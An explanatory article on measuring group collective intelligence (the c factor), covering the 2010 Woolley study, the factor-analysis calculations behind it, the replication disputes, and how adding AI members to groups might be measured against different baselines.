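# Does Adding AI Members Raise or Lower a Group's Measured Intelligence?

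## What does it mean to measure a group's intelligence?

In psychology and the study of organizations, collective intelligence means how well people think and work together. Since 2010, many psychologists have measured it as a single number, the collective intelligence factor or c, which is supposed to capture how well a group does across many different tasks. In an older line of research, psychologists compare a group with its own members to see whether working together achieved anything the members could not have achieved separately. AI systems now join groups as members, contributing to the discussion and doing a share of the work. Whether they make a group more intelligent depends a good deal on which measure a researcher uses and what the researcher compares the new group with.

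### From test scores to a general factor

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 0 for no relation. A standard deviation is the typical distance of scores from their average. An effect size expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that a gain on a typing task and a gain on a quiz can stand side by side. (Hedges' g, a common version of the effect size, shares a letter with the g of intelligence research and nothing else.)

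In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared how boys at a preparatory school stood in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and a test of telling apart two nearly identical tones. All fifteen correlations among the six were positive, and they ranged from 0.40 between music and the tone test to 0.83 between classics and French. A boy who stood high in one subject therefore tended to stand high in the others, though Spearman noted that the best musician in the school was far from outstanding intellectually.

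A century of testing has supported Spearman's finding that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, the paper that introduced c, call this arguably the most replicated finding in psychology. They note that performance on different tasks could instead have been largely unrelated, if each task drew on its own set of capacities, or even negatively related, if practice at one meant neglect of another.

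Factor analysis is the method that turns this pattern into a single quantity. Suppose that each person has some hidden quantity F, and that a score on any test is partly F and partly something peculiar to that test, luck included:

score on test j = (loading of test j) × F + remainder

Here F and every score are in standard deviations from the average, and the loading is the correlation between the test and F. If the remainders are uncorrelated with F and with one another, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. For example, three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. The analyst works backward from the correlations to find the loadings that reproduce them most closely, then checks the fit. One factor is enough if little is left unexplained; otherwise the analyst needs a second or third. With only three tests, some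 set of loadings will nearly always fit perfectly, so the check is useful only with more tests. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that goes with the factor, which in this example is 64%, 49% and 36%, or about half on average.

According to Woolley and colleagues, the first factor in a battery of mental tests generally accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in scores, and each later factor accounts for much less. Psychologists call this first factor general intelligence, or g. A tester can estimate it in an hour or less, and it predicts school grades, success in many occupations and life expectancy.

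What g is remains a separate question, because a factor summarizes a table of correlations, and many different mechanisms could produce the same table. Spearman wrote of "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" and deliberately left its nature out of the inquiry. He gave the example of two men whose wealth rises and falls together. They may simply own shares in the same stock, but a correlation can also come from a more complicated interaction of forces, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone. This caution seems even more important for groups, which have no single brain where a general ability could reside.

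### The same method applied to groups

Woolley and colleagues defined c, by analogy with individual intelligence, as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks. To look for it, a researcher gives many groups the same battery of tasks and scores each group on each task as if it were one person. If groups that do well on one task tend to do well on the others, and a single factor accounts for much of that pattern, that factor is c. The team reported finding such a factor in 2010. They could instead have found several independent factors of about equal importance, as researchers typically do with personality.

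By this definition, c is a property of the group, not of its individual members. Woolley and colleagues wanted to know whether c could predict performance beyond what the members' own abilities would predict. An average of the members' test scores could never do that.

The variety of tasks matters as well. Woolley, in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, contrasts c with traditional team research, which mostly studies what makes a team good at one task. She adds that the tasks in a battery should differ more in the kind of collaboration they require than in subject matter. Generating ideas works best when members pursue different lines of thought. Bargaining requires them to reconcile conflicting interests, and retyping a text together in a shared document requires them to avoid interfering with each other's work. If a battery contained only quiz questions, a common factor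 in the scores might reflect little more than general knowledge.

A group's c (collective intelligence) score shows where it stands relative to other groups that took the same battery of tasks under the same scoring rules. The score has no natural zero, and one group's performance on a single task gives no evidence about c.

### Comparing a group with its own members

The older approach doesn't require a battery of tasks or many other groups for comparison, but it does require a baseline, which is harder to choose than it may seem. In *Group Performance and Leadership*, Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012) give the example of a fictitious experiment in which individuals pull an average of 100 kg and groups of four pull 105 kg. The groups pull more than the individuals, but that doesn't justify group work. The sensible baseline is what Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck call the group's potential, which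 is what the same four people would achieve if they worked independently and their efforts were combined as well as possible.

How to combine the members' efforts depends on the task, and researchers still use a classification that the psychologist Ivan Steiner published in 1972. When contributions add up, as in pulling a weight, the group's potential is their sum, in this case 400 kg. When the group has to settle on one member's answer to a problem, its potential is the performance of its best member. When everyone must succeed, as with climbers on one rope, its potential is the performance of its weakest member. Each added member therefore raises the potential for weight-pulling, raises it by less and less for problem-solving, and tends to lower it for the climb.

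Steiner then wrote a group's result as a subtraction:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Process loss is the difference between what the members could achieve and what the group does achieve. For the imaginary weight-pullers, it is 295 kg. *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* calls Steiner's outlook pessimistic because he held that groups don't work as productively as possible and so can hardly reach their potential. The equation had no term for a group that exceeds its potential until Richard Hackman and Charles Morris added process gain in 1975.

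Groups often perform worse than their members' abilities would allow. Brainstorming experiments compare a real group with a "nominal" group, the same number of people writing down ideas alone in separate rooms. The experimenter pools the lists and counts each duplicate once. Real groups hardly ever match the nominal groups' total, and Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck attribute this mainly to the fact that only one person can speak at a time while the rest wait. Groups also fail to use answers they already have. In a 1954 study of American aircrews, crews failed to adopt the correct solution a tenth of the time when the pilot had worked it out before the discussion, and a third of the time when the gunner, the lowest in status, had done so.

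A group shows synergy when it does better than its parts. Janssens, Meslec and Leenders (2022), in *Collective intelligence in teams*, distinguish weak synergy, where the team beats its average member, from strong synergy, where it beats its best one. *The Task Space* had 1,231 people work on 20 tasks, alone or in groups of three or six, and compared the groups with equal numbers of people who had worked separately. The groups outperformed a randomly chosen individual in 93% of the experimental conditions but the best individual in only 26%.

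Janssens and colleagues note that scholars often use "team synergy" and "collective intelligence" interchangeably. I think this is a mistake, or at least invites one, because a team can score high on one and low on the other. A team of experts that beats nearly every other team on every task in the battery, but never does better than its best member would have done alone, has a high c and no synergy. A team of beginners might outdo its own best member on many puzzles and still rank near the bottom, with plenty of synergy and a low c.

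### When an AI system counts as a member

Computing researchers have argued since the 1960s over whether computers should be partners or tools. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the debate to J. C. R. Licklider, who imagined the computer as a colleague in a "symbiosis", and Douglas Engelbart, who wanted systems that extend human intellect and stay under human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman sides with Engelbart today, rejecting talk of AI "teammates" in favor of "supertools".

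Experimenters use the word "teammate" loosely. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) cites a review of 53 experiments by Hughes and Habli, in which nearly half of the supposed teammates were assistants that worked in turns with one person, who always started the exchange. Hughes and Habli, in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), found it difficult to say how the AI in some of these teams was more than a simple tool. *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week experiment, uses the word more strictly, for an AI that takes initiative, adopts a role and stays with the group throughout its work. Requiring the AI to stay for weeks would exclude most laboratory experiments on the subject, which last a single session.

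For measuring groups, a more modest distinction is enough. An AI is a member when it takes part in the group's shared work or discussion, where everyone can see and respond to what it contributes, and a tool when one person consults it privately. If one of three colleagues asks a chatbot a question on her phone and passes on the answer, the chatbot is a tool, and the others hear the answer as hers. If the same chatbot posts in the chat that all three are using, it is a member. In Steiner's terms, private use mainly changes the group's potential, by changing what a person brings to the group. A member may do that too, but it also takes up some of the conversation and can steer it, so it may cause process losses of its own or prevent some that the people would otherwise have caused.

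### What "adding AI" can mean

The most obvious experiment compares the same kind of group with and without an AI member, such as three people against three people plus an AI system. This tests whether a team would gain by adding the system. But the mixed group is also larger, and on many tasks an extra participant of any kind raises the group's potential performance, so a gain could come from having a fourth member.

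A researcher can keep the group's size fixed by giving the AI system a seat that a person would have filled. The study then compares an AI member with a human one in the same place. People may also behave differently when they know that a member is an AI system, so some experimenters conceal this. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), participants correctly identified their AI teammates as AI only 30.8% of the time. Concealment separates the effect of what the AI member does from the effect of what people think of AI, but it is less like ordinary workplaces, where people mostly know which members are AI.

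Neither experiment includes the AI system working alone, a comparison that matters for deciding whether the people are still needed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two standards. "Human augmentation" means that people with AI do better than people without it. "Human-AI synergy" means that the combination beats both the people alone and the AI alone, the counterpart of strong synergy in human groups. They pooled 106 experiments and found augmentation on average but not synergy. They point out that most people who talk about the promise of combining humans and AI mean synergy, since otherwise one would just use whichever was better. Augmentation is still the right standard where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

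Whether adding an AI member raises or lowers a group's score depends on what the group is compared with. In an invented example, three people working together score 60 out of 100 on a task, an AI system working alone scores 80, and the three people and the AI system working together score 72. The mixed group scores 12 points higher than the people alone and 8 points lower than the AI system alone. If scores on this task have a standard deviation of 10, those are effect sizes of +1.2 and −0.8, both large. If adding a fourth person instead would have brought the group to 66, then adding the AI system raised the score by 6 points more than adding a person would have.

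A score of 72 on one task does not measure c, the group's general ability. To find out whether an AI member changes c, a researcher has to give a whole battery of tasks to many groups with and without an AI member, and score them all on one common scale. The common scale matters because correlations don't depend on averages. Suppose the AI member added exactly 12 points to every mixed group's score on every task. The correlations among tasks would not change, and neither would the factor, so a researcher who analyzed the mixed groups alone would miss the gain. If the AI member instead helped some groups mainly with puzzles and others mainly with bargaining, average scores might rise while the correlations among tasks weakened, and at some point there would be no single general ability left to compare.

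## What did the 2010 study find, and how is the score calculated?

Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris, Alex Pentland, Nada Hashmi and Thomas Malone looked for c in two studies with a total of 699 people and published the results in *Science* in 2010.

### The tasks and the groups

In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 120 people to 40 groups of three. Chabris reports in *Collective Intelligence as a Central Characteristic of Small Groups* that participants were 18 to 66 years old, with an average age of 32, and that about half were men. Each person first took an intelligence test alone. The groups then worked together face to face for up to five hours.

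To choose the tasks, the researchers used a scheme that the psychologist Joseph McGrath published in 1984. McGrath sorted group tasks by what members have to do together: generate ideas, choose an answer, negotiate over conflicting interests, or execute a piece of work. The battery had five tasks and covered all four categories. Woolley (2013), in *Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, gives examples of the tasks and their scoring:

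- Brainstorming (generate). The group lists uses for a brick, and the score depends on the number and quality of the ideas.
- Matrix puzzles (choose). The group works out which shape completes a pattern, and the score is the number of correct answers.
- Shopping trip (negotiate). Members have different shopping lists and one shared car. They plan a route that gets each of them as many items as possible from the best shops, and the group's score is the sum of the members' scores.
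- Typing (execute). Members copy a difficult text into a shared online document against the clock. The score is the number of words typed, minus errors and skipped words.

The fifth task was moral reasoning, in which the group had to agree on a moral judgment. In McGrath's scheme this is also a choosing task, but one with no demonstrably right answer.

Groups differed widely on some of these tasks. The weakest group solved 2 matrix puzzles and the strongest 17, and typing scores ran from 148 to 1,169. At the end of the session, each group played checkers against a computer. The researchers kept this criterion task out of the battery so that they could test whether c predicted performance on a new task. In *g versus c*, a review of research on c, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) describe it as a single match, played by the whole group in front of one screen after five minutes of training.

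Study 2 had 579 people in 152 groups of two to five, at two sites. The groups did a battery of five tasks, and some did five more, including completing words, solving spatial problems, estimating quantities and reproducing a piece of art. The criterion task was harder than checkers. Each group had ten minutes to plan and twenty to build a house, a garage and a pool from limited materials under a strict building code.

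### From ten correlations to one factor

Five tasks make ten pairs. Across the 40 groups in Study 1, Woolley and colleagues found these correlations:

| | Brainstorming | Matrix puzzles | Moral reasoning | Shopping trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix puzzles | 0.30 | | | |
| Moral reasoning | 0.12 | 0.27 | | |
| Shopping trip | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.18 | |
| Typing | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

All ten correlations are positive, as expected if groups have a general ability, and they average 0.28. That is below the lowest correlation among Spearman's schoolboys, 0.40, but it isn't low for a modern set of tests. Chabris reports an average correlation of 0.23 across seven mental tests given to 111 individuals. With only 40 groups, each figure in the table could easily be off by 0.3 in either direction, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single entry.

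In a factor analysis, one factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, while the next largest accounted for only 18%. The 43% can be calculated almost exactly from the average correlation.

Express every score in standard deviations, so that each task contributes one unit of variance (the square of the standard deviation) and the battery of k tasks contributes k units. Now add up each group's k scores. If the tasks were unrelated, the variance of the total would simply be k. Each correlation adds to it, because a group that is high on one task is then likely to be high on another, and with an average correlation of r the variance of the total comes to k + k(k − 1)r. Dividing by k puts the total on the same footing as a single task and gives 1 + (k − 1)r. Statisticians call the corresponding figure for a factor its eigenvalue, which is the number of tasks' worth of variance that the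 factor accounts for. As a share of the whole battery:

share of the first factor ≈ (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With five tasks and an average correlation of 0.277, the eigenvalue is about 2.11 and the share about 42%. The real figure is slightly higher because factor analysis uses the task weights that make the share as large as possible, rather than equal weights.

Under this formula, the first factor's share can't be zero. If the five tasks were unrelated, r would be 0 and the first factor would still account for one task's worth of variance out of five, or 20%. With a small number of groups it would account for more, because some tasks would correlate by chance. Researchers use parallel analysis to find out how much more. They generate random scores for unrelated tasks, run the factor analysis on those, and keep only the real factors that are larger than the random ones. Woolley and colleagues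 reported a threshold of 1.38, which is 28% of the variance in a five-task battery, so the observed 43% should be compared with 28% rather than zero. The next factor, at 18%, is well under the threshold.

The percentage of variance that the first factor explains depends partly on the number of tasks, so it isn't comparable between batteries of different lengths. Two unrelated tasks would give a first factor of 50%, at the top of the 30 to 50% range that is typical for intelligence tests. If the average correlation stayed at 0.28, a battery of ten tasks would give about 35%, and a very long battery would get close to 28%. Chabris's seven individual tests gave a g of 36%, and the formula gives 38% for seven group tasks with an average correlation of 0.28. The resemblance between c and g that Woolley and colleagues noticed therefore holds up when the batteries are the same length. But a similar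 percentage is weak evidence that c and g are the same kind of thing, since Chabris also shows a first factor of 35% for 84 mice on six tests, mostly mazes and puzzles.

The 43% includes some variance specific to individual tasks, such as luck in the brainstorming session or a skill that only typing requires. A stricter method, principal axis extraction, tries to count only the variance that tasks share. By that method, the factor accounted for 31% in Study 1 and 35% in Study 2. Rowe and colleagues list the loadings as 0.73 for matrix puzzles, 0.69 for typing, 0.57 for the shopping trip, 0.36 for moral reasoning and 0.32 for brainstorming. Squaring these loadings and averaging the results gives the same 31%. The factor thus accounts for about half of the variation in puzzle scores but only a tenth of the variation in brainstorming scores.

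Some methodologists recommend that this average be at least 50%. Rowe and colleagues point out that individual intelligence tests may also fall short of that. A four-part test they looked at had an average of 30%.

A single factor fit the data well. For matrix puzzles and typing, the product of the loadings is 0.50, equal to the observed correlation. The largest error among the ten pairs is for brainstorming and typing, where the product is 0.22 and the observed correlation is 0.13. Woolley and colleagues found no significant discrepancy in a formal test (P = 0.89). If the one-factor model were true, larger discrepancies would occur by chance 89% of the time. With 40 groups, though, such a test would probably not detect a moderately wrong model.

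In Study 2, the first factor explained 44% of the variance in the five main tasks, and the next factor explained 20%. A further test found no significant difference between the factor structures of the two studies. The results were more uneven across all ten tasks. According to Rowe and colleagues, 93% of the correlations were positive, but the loadings ranged from 0.75 for word completion to 0.23 for the shopping trip and 0.11 for moral reasoning, and the average squared loading was 22%. A general factor in this sense can therefore be almost unrelated to some of the tasks used to derive it. Later researchers have disagreed about whether one factor is enough, and Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, prefer a hierarchy with three.

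### Calculating one group's score

Once the loadings are known, each group gets a single c score. This is a weighted sum of the group's task scores, each measured in standard deviations above or below the average group. Tasks with higher loadings get larger weights. The c score is scaled so that the average group scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

There are several ways to set the weights, and Rowe and colleagues note that most studies of c don't report which one they used. A common choice is

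weight ∝ loading / (1 − loading²)

which favors tasks that have a high loading and little variation of their own. With the Study 1 loadings, this rule produces a score that correlates with the five tasks at 0.38, 0.85, 0.42, 0.66 and 0.80. The published correlations between c and the tasks are 0.38, 0.86, 0.42, 0.66 and 0.80, so the researchers must have used this rule or something very close to it.

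Here is the calculation for an invented group, using the real averages and standard deviations from Study 1:

| Task | Average | Standard deviation | This group | In standard deviations | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 28.3 | 11.4 | 34 | +0.50 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Matrix puzzles | 11.1 | 3.0 | 14 | +0.98 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Moral reasoning | 57.4 | 11.0 | 57 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
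| Shopping trip | 46.9 | 19.6 | 57 | +0.51 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Typing | 596 | 264 | 860 | +1.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The group's c is the sum of the last column, about 1.06, which is roughly one standard deviation above the average of these 40 groups. The real scores ranged from −2.67 to 1.56.

The weights are very unequal. Solving one more matrix puzzle would raise this group's c by 0.16, as much as about sixteen more brainstorming points would. A group two standard deviations above average on puzzles and typing, and average on everything else, would have a c of about 1.8, higher than any group in the study. So a new member who was exceptionally good at puzzles and typing, as an AI system might well be, could move a group to the top of the ranking without improving its brainstorming, bargaining or moral reasoning.

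### What the score predicted

In her later chapter on assessing groups, Woolley writes that a single factor "predicted" over 40% of the variance in performance. This is a little misleading because a factor that summarizes five scores will naturally be related to them, so the real test of prediction is the criterion task.

In Study 1, c correlated with the checkers score at 0.52, so it accounted for 27% of the variation in checkers. With 40 groups, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.7. The full battery predicted checkers somewhat better than any one of its tasks. Typing alone correlated with checkers at 0.44, the shopping trip, matrix puzzles and moral reasoning at between 0.37 and 0.39, and brainstorming at 0.17.

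The members' own intelligence was a much weaker predictor of checkers scores. A group's checkers score had a correlation of 0.18 with its members' average intelligence and 0.13 with the intelligence of its most intelligent member, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. When the researchers used c and average intelligence together to predict checkers scores, a group one standard deviation higher on c scored 0.51 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.08 for a group one standard deviation higher on average intelligence.

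Results for the building task in Study 2 were similar but weaker. In the combined analysis, the figure was 0.36 for c, 0.05 for average intelligence and 0.12 for the intelligence of the most intelligent member. Rowe and colleagues report a simple correlation of 0.28 between c and the building score, which means c accounts for 8% of the variation in that score.

Woolley and colleagues also had 63 people do the building task alone. Individuals' intelligence predicted their performance, with a correlation of 0.33, whereas the correlation between groups' average intelligence and their performance was 0.18 and not significant. These results don't really show that intelligence stops mattering in groups, because the gap between 0.33 and 0.18 could easily be chance with samples of this size. Random assignment also makes groups more alike in average intelligence than individuals are, so differences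 in intelligence can explain less of the variation in group performance.

### Smart groups and smart members

In the two studies combined, c had a correlation of 0.15 with members' average intelligence and 0.19 with the intelligence of the highest-scoring member. Both correlations are statistically significant but small, equivalent to 2% and 4% of the variation in c. Malone made the same point to MIT News, saying that intelligent members are no guarantee of an intelligent group.

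The weak link between c and members' intelligence is probably the most surprising result in the paper, especially since the groups in Study 1 solved matrix puzzles like those in the individual intelligence test, which used half the items from the standard Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. A group's puzzle score correlated at only 0.19 with its members' average on the individual test, and at 0.33 with its best member's score. Steiner's theory sets a group's potential on problems with a right answer at the level of its best member, so one would expect a closer relation. Perhaps the groups were bad at using their best member. It is also possible that an 18-item test measured the members too crudely, or that 40 groups were too few to estimate the relation accurately. Researchers outside Woolley's circle have since found a stronger link between c and members' intelligence, as Rowe and colleagues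 report.

### What went with a high score

The researchers also looked for characteristics of groups that went with a high c. In Study 2, people rated their group's cohesion and their own satisfaction and motivation, but these ratings had little or no correlation with c. Woolley gives the correlations as −0.12, −0.07 and −0.01, respectively.

Three other characteristics did correlate with c. One was the members' average social sensitivity, with a correlation of 0.26. The researchers measured it with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which test-takers look at photographs of people's eyes and choose which of four words, such as playful, comforting, irritated or bored, describes what the person is feeling.

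Another was how equally members took turns speaking. Some of the groups wore sociometric badges from Pentland's laboratory at MIT, which recorded who spoke and when. Groups whose members varied more in their number of speaking turns tended to have a lower c, with a correlation of −0.41. This is the strongest of the three correlations, but it comes from the fewest groups. Its size and reported P value of 0.01 suggest a few dozen.

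The proportion of women in a group also correlated with its score, at 0.23. Malone told MIT News that the researchers hadn't planned to study gender and that the result surprised them. They attributed most of the correlation to social sensitivity, because the women in the sample scored higher on the eyes test than the men.

The correlation was 0.26 for average social sensitivity and 0.15 for average intelligence. With fewer than 200 groups, that difference could be chance, though the figures are often quoted as if social skill were far ahead of intelligence. The three characteristics are also hard to separate from one another. When the researchers entered all three into one analysis, using the groups with complete data, each had similar predictive power and only social sensitivity reached statistical significance, just barely (P = 0.05).

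The two studies give better grounds for treating social sensitivity as a cause than for treating turn-taking as one. People were assigned to groups at random, so a group can't have become socially sensitive as a result of doing well, although its members may also have had other useful traits. Nobody told the groups how to divide the conversation, so members may have shared it more evenly because the work was going well or because everyone happened to have something to contribute.

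## Has the collective intelligence factor been replicated?

Woolley and her collaborators have found c every time they have reported looking for it. Other researchers have mostly found that groups good at one task tend to be good at others, but they explain the pattern differently, and in two samples they didn't find it. Much of the disagreement stems from which tasks the groups did and how well the researchers measured members' individual intelligence.

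### Groups that could only type

Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not As Smart As We Think*, looked for c in groups whose members couldn't see or hear one another. They put 324 people into 86 groups of three to five, who worked together over Gmail chat. The groups listed ideas for attracting tourists to their town, picked the two best of four college applicants and planned a shared shopping trip. Barlow and Dennis added a fourth task, running a candy factory for maximum profit, because they thought it combined the demands of the other three.

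Barlow and Dennis report in LSE Business Review (*‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, 2017) that the average correlation between any two tasks was −0.05. In 2010 the average was 0.28. Chance is a poor explanation for this difference, since with 86 groups a correlation is typically off by only about 0.1. Rowe and colleagues' 2021 review gives the candy task's correlations with the other three as 0.02, 0.01 and 0.15, so those three must have correlated with one another at about −0.16 on average.

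The first factor in these data still accounted for 42% of the variation, almost the same share as in 2010. That percentage alone does not establish a replication, because the first factor would account for 33% even if the three tasks were unrelated. Negative correlations also increase its share, just as positive ones do, because the factor then separates groups that are good at one task from groups that are good at another.

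Barlow and Dennis concluded that the 2010 factor reflects skill at working face to face, which doesn't carry over to text. Members of the original team had evidence against this. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014) gave eight tasks to 32 groups that talked in person and 36 groups that could only type. The first factor accounted for 49% of the variation in the talking groups and 41% in the typing groups. It would account for about 13% if the eight tasks were unrelated, before any allowance for chance. All the correlations between tasks were positive.

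If typing doesn't explain the result, the tasks are the most likely explanation. Rowe and colleagues object that three tasks are too few and that there is little evidence that these three measure mental ability reliably. They add that the candy task can't have combined the demands of the others, or it would have correlated with them. Barlow and Dennis had already answered part of this objection. Before the main experiment, they gave the four tasks to 91 people working alone. The scores formed a single factor, which correlated with an established intelligence test at 0.32. The tasks therefore worked as an intelligence test for individuals but not for groups, and even for individuals the test was very rough, sharing only a tenth of its variation with the established one.

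Barlow's doctoral dissertation contains a more informative experiment. The 64 groups that did not prepare again showed no factor, and only one of the three correlations among their tasks was positive. Another 65 groups prepared for each task in a way that left less to coordinate and more for members to do individually. In these groups c did appear. All three correlations were positive, and the first factor accounted for 46% of the variation and correlated with members' average intelligence at 0.34.

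### Members' intelligence under another name

*Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) most directly challenges the 2010 paper, disputing its claim that c has little to do with members' intelligence. Bates and Gupta ran three studies, two in Britain and one in India, with a total of 312 people in 106 groups of two to four. Each group did five tasks. In all three studies every correlation between tasks was positive, which replicated the basic pattern. But members' average intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups. When Bates and Gupta combined two of the studies, they judged the relation between individual and group intelligence to be "indistinguishable from 100%".

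The corresponding figure in 2010 was 2%. Part of the gap could come from the method. Bates and Gupta used a structural equation model, which is a factor analysis that also estimates how other variables relate to the factor itself, with the luck in each score removed. Woolley and colleagues correlated intelligence with the groups' actual c scores, luck included. We can estimate how much difference that makes. The reliability of a score is the correlation we would expect between it and the score from a second, equally long battery of similar tasks. With k tasks and an average correlation of r between them:

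reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A score based on five tasks with an average correlation of 0.28 has a reliability of 0.66. Dividing the 2010 correlation of 0.15 by the square root of that reliability corrects for random measurement error and raises the correlation to 0.18. If the individual intelligence test was equally unreliable, the correlation rises to 0.23, which accounts for 5% of the variance between groups. Measurement error therefore can't explain the gap between 2% and 80%.

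The choice of tasks probably explains more. Rowe and colleagues note that Bates and Gupta's battery contained tasks known to depend heavily on g, and that two of these, filling in missing letters and thinking of words, correlated at 0.80. Individual intelligence is likely to predict group scores on a battery that resembles an individual intelligence test. Imbimbo and colleagues had 550 high-school students take half of a matrix-puzzle test alone and the other half in groups of five, and individual success strongly predicted group success.

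Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) found in *High-performing teams* that members' average intelligence correlated at 0.69 with their group's score on matrix puzzles but at only 0.24 with its total score on five tasks. But similarity between the tests can't be the whole explanation either, because the same correlation for matrix puzzles was only 0.19 in the 2010 study. This difference is larger than we would expect from chance, even with only 29 groups in one study and 40 in the other.

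Rowe and colleagues collected the correlation between c and members' average intelligence from five samples totaling 345 groups. It averaged 0.19 overall, 0.10 in the three samples from the original team, and 0.32 in the two independent ones. The independent figure is based on only 94 groups and doesn't include Bates and Gupta's. But even a correlation of 0.32 corresponds to about a tenth of the variation in c, far less than 80%.

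### Low effort and separate answers

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalyzed six published samples, including both from 2010. They argued that the evidence for the collective intelligence factor (c) was weak and that two statistical problems might have produced much of that evidence.

Credé and Howardson's main objection is that the general factor explains little of the variation on many of the tasks, such as moral reasoning, which had a loading of 0.11 in the second 2010 study. Across the 49 loadings that Rowe and colleagues list, including those from later work, the factor accounts for an average of 30% of the variation in a task. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that Credé and Howardson had misinterpreted this evidence. Rowe and colleagues partly agree with that reply, because psychologists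 accept g even though batteries of individual tests often contain low, zero or even negative correlations. A few badly chosen tasks therefore need not rule out a general factor.

Credé and Howardson also suspected that some groups weren't trying. Hunt (2017), in *We need to reconsider how we work as a team*, reports Credé's example of a team that had ten minutes to list uses for a brick, with a point for every use however impractical, and scored zero. A few such groups can create a general factor out of nothing. Suppose that in most groups the scores on different tasks are unrelated, but that a share p of the groups barely try and land d standard deviations lower on every task. The correlation between any two tasks is then

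r = p(1 − p)d² / (1 + p(1 − p)d²)

If four groups out of 40 make no effort (p = 0.1) and score two standard deviations lower on every task (d = 2), the correlation between tasks is 0.26. This is close to the 0.28 in the 2010 study, even though the example assumes no general ability. In a battery of five tasks, the first factor would account for about 41% of the variation.

It is unclear whether some groups in the first 2010 study gave up. The c scores ran from −2.67 to 1.56, so the worst groups were further from the average than the best ones. We would expect this if a few groups had given up, but also if a few were simply bad at the tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone say that the data don't support low effort as an explanation. A group that shirks on one task will probably shirk on the next, so a score that measures willingness could still be useful to a manager, but it shouldn't be called intelligence.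 Rowe and colleagues point out that if a member contributes nothing to the battery and then nothing to the criterion task, c will predict the criterion task for that reason alone.

The other statistical problem is that the data are nested, meaning that each group's score comes from several individuals with abilities of their own. If the members never spoke, a group's score on each task might simply be the average of their separate answers. Averaging over n randomly assigned members divides both the variance of each task and the covariance between tasks by n. Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so it stays the same as for individuals. Chabris's 111 individuals had an average correlation of 0.23 across seven mental tests, so we would expect about the same from groups whose members were randomly assigned and never spoke. Hunt reports that Credé thought something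 like this had happened, with members working out separate answers that the team then averaged.

Pooling answers can give a group a higher score than its average member, even if the members never work together. Rowe and colleagues describe a study in which Kosinski and others randomly combined people's answers to an online matrix test into imaginary groups, using the most common answer to each question. The individuals had an average IQ of 122, and the imaginary groups of twelve scored 145.

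If the nested-data argument is right and c is only an average of members' abilities, c should correlate strongly with a good measure of those abilities. Bates and Gupta found a strong correlation, and the original team found a weak one. But the short puzzle test in the first 2010 study can't have captured everything that members brought to typing or brainstorming, so a weak correlation doesn't rule the argument out. Credé and Howardson also ran simulations in which little common variation remained at the group level once they accounted for individual ability. But the simulations depend on assumptions about how individual ability affects group scores, and Credé and Howardson didn't examine whether c predicts performance on criterion tasks.

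Credé also objected more broadly that a good production team and a good creative team need different skills, and that a Marine Corps fire team wouldn't do well at surgery. This is a weak argument against c, because a highly intelligent lawyer can't do surgery either, and nobody takes that as evidence against g.

### Two reviews of the evidence

Rowe and colleagues searched for every attempt to measure c between the 2010 paper and November 2019. They found 14 studies with 19 separate samples and 1,359 groups in all. Twelve samples came from Woolley and her collaborators, who succeeded every time they tried to reproduce c. The other seven samples had 350 groups in total, and Rowe and colleagues concluded that these attempts all failed, wholly or in part.

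| Independent sample | Groups | Tasks in battery | First factor | Positive correlations | What the researchers concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow and Dennis | 86 | 3, plus the candy task | 42% | 3 of 6 | No factor |
| Barlow's dissertation, no preparation | 64 | 3 | Not reported | 1 of 3 | No factor |
| Barlow's dissertation, with preparation | 65 | 3 | 46% | 3 of 3 | A factor, related to members' intelligence |
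| Bates and Gupta, study 1 | 26 | 5 | 40% | 10 of 10 | A factor, explained by members' intelligence |
| Bates and Gupta, study 2 | 40 | 5 | 50% | 10 of 10 | The same |
| Bates and Gupta, study 3 | 40 | 5 | Not reported | 10 of 10 | The same |
| Rowe, Hattie and Munro | 29 | 5 | 41% | 10 of 10 | Two factors |

The studies described as failed replications had quite different results. In five of the seven samples, every correlation was positive, and the first factors were on average about as large as in the original team's samples (44% against 43%). Most of these researchers saw the same pattern as Woolley but rejected her explanation of it. Rowe and colleagues themselves remark on "stark differences in how similar datasets were interpreted".

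The neat split by authorship is still troubling, though it has more than one possible cause. The original team and its collaborators mostly used their own set of tasks, while independent researchers chose others. None of the 19 samples directly replicated the 2010 tasks and procedures. Analysts also have to decide how many factors to keep and which rival explanations to test, and people who believe in c may decide differently from people who doubt it. The skeptics also have a stake in the outcome, since Rowe collected one of the seven independent samples and Barlow was involved in three.

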